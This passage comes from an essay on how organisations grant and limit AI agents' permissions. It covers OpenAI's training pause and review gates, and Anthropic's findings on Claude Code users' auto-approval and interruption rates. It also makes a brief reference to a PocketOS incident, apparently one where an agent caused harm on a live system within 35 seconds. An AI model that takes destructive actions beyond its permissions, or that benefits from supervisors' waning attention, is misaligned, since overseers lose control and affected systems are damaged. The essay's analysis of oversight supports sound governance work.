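When the pause ended, OpenAI resumed training but did not restore the live connection. Stopping an agent and setting its permissions afterwards are separate decisions, though organisations often treat them as one. Stopping it is urgent and usually temporary, while its later permissions depend on whether it needs them. A company whose agent looks up product manuals on the web could similarly give it downloaded copies, which would also remove the risk of customers' details leaking through search queries.

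OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. It has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As in an expansion review, the people who want the wider access have to argue for it.

OpenAI is describing its own conduct, and few organisations train frontier models or could stop their main work for eleven days. A halt after 35 seconds would also have been too late for PocketOS.

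### More freedom with experience

People also extend agents' autonomy without any review. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

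Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, because they can simply refuse a request. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. If this is right, experienced users are still paying attention, and they may have good reason to trust the agent, since they have seen what it does well and where it fails.

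The figures have other possible explanations. People who had bad results may have given up on the agent, so the remaining experienced users would be more trusting even if nobody's opinion had changed. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn. Some interruptions only add information or change the request. Users may also switch off approvals because clicking is tedious, rather than because they have judged the agent to be reliable.

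Anthropic's later experiment makes it more plausible that habit is part of the explanation. Its testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, although they had no new evidence that the agent was safe. But this decline happened over hours, so it can't show why people change their settings over months.

To tell earned trust from habit, we would need to know whether users interrupt at the right moments. If trust is earned, experienced users would stop more harmful actions than beginners do, keep manual approval for risky work, and return to it after a serious mistake or a change of model. Users acting out of habit would use automatic approval for both a test project and a live database. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% doesn't settle this, because it treats all interruptions equally and leaves out the harmful actions that nobody interrupted.

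Both probably contribute, in proportions that vary between users. An organisation shouldn't take its staff's growing use of automatic approval as evidence that an agent is ready for more access. It can let staff choose the setting in a sandbox, where a wrong choice does little harm, and block automatic approval on live systems until an expansion review has approved the change.
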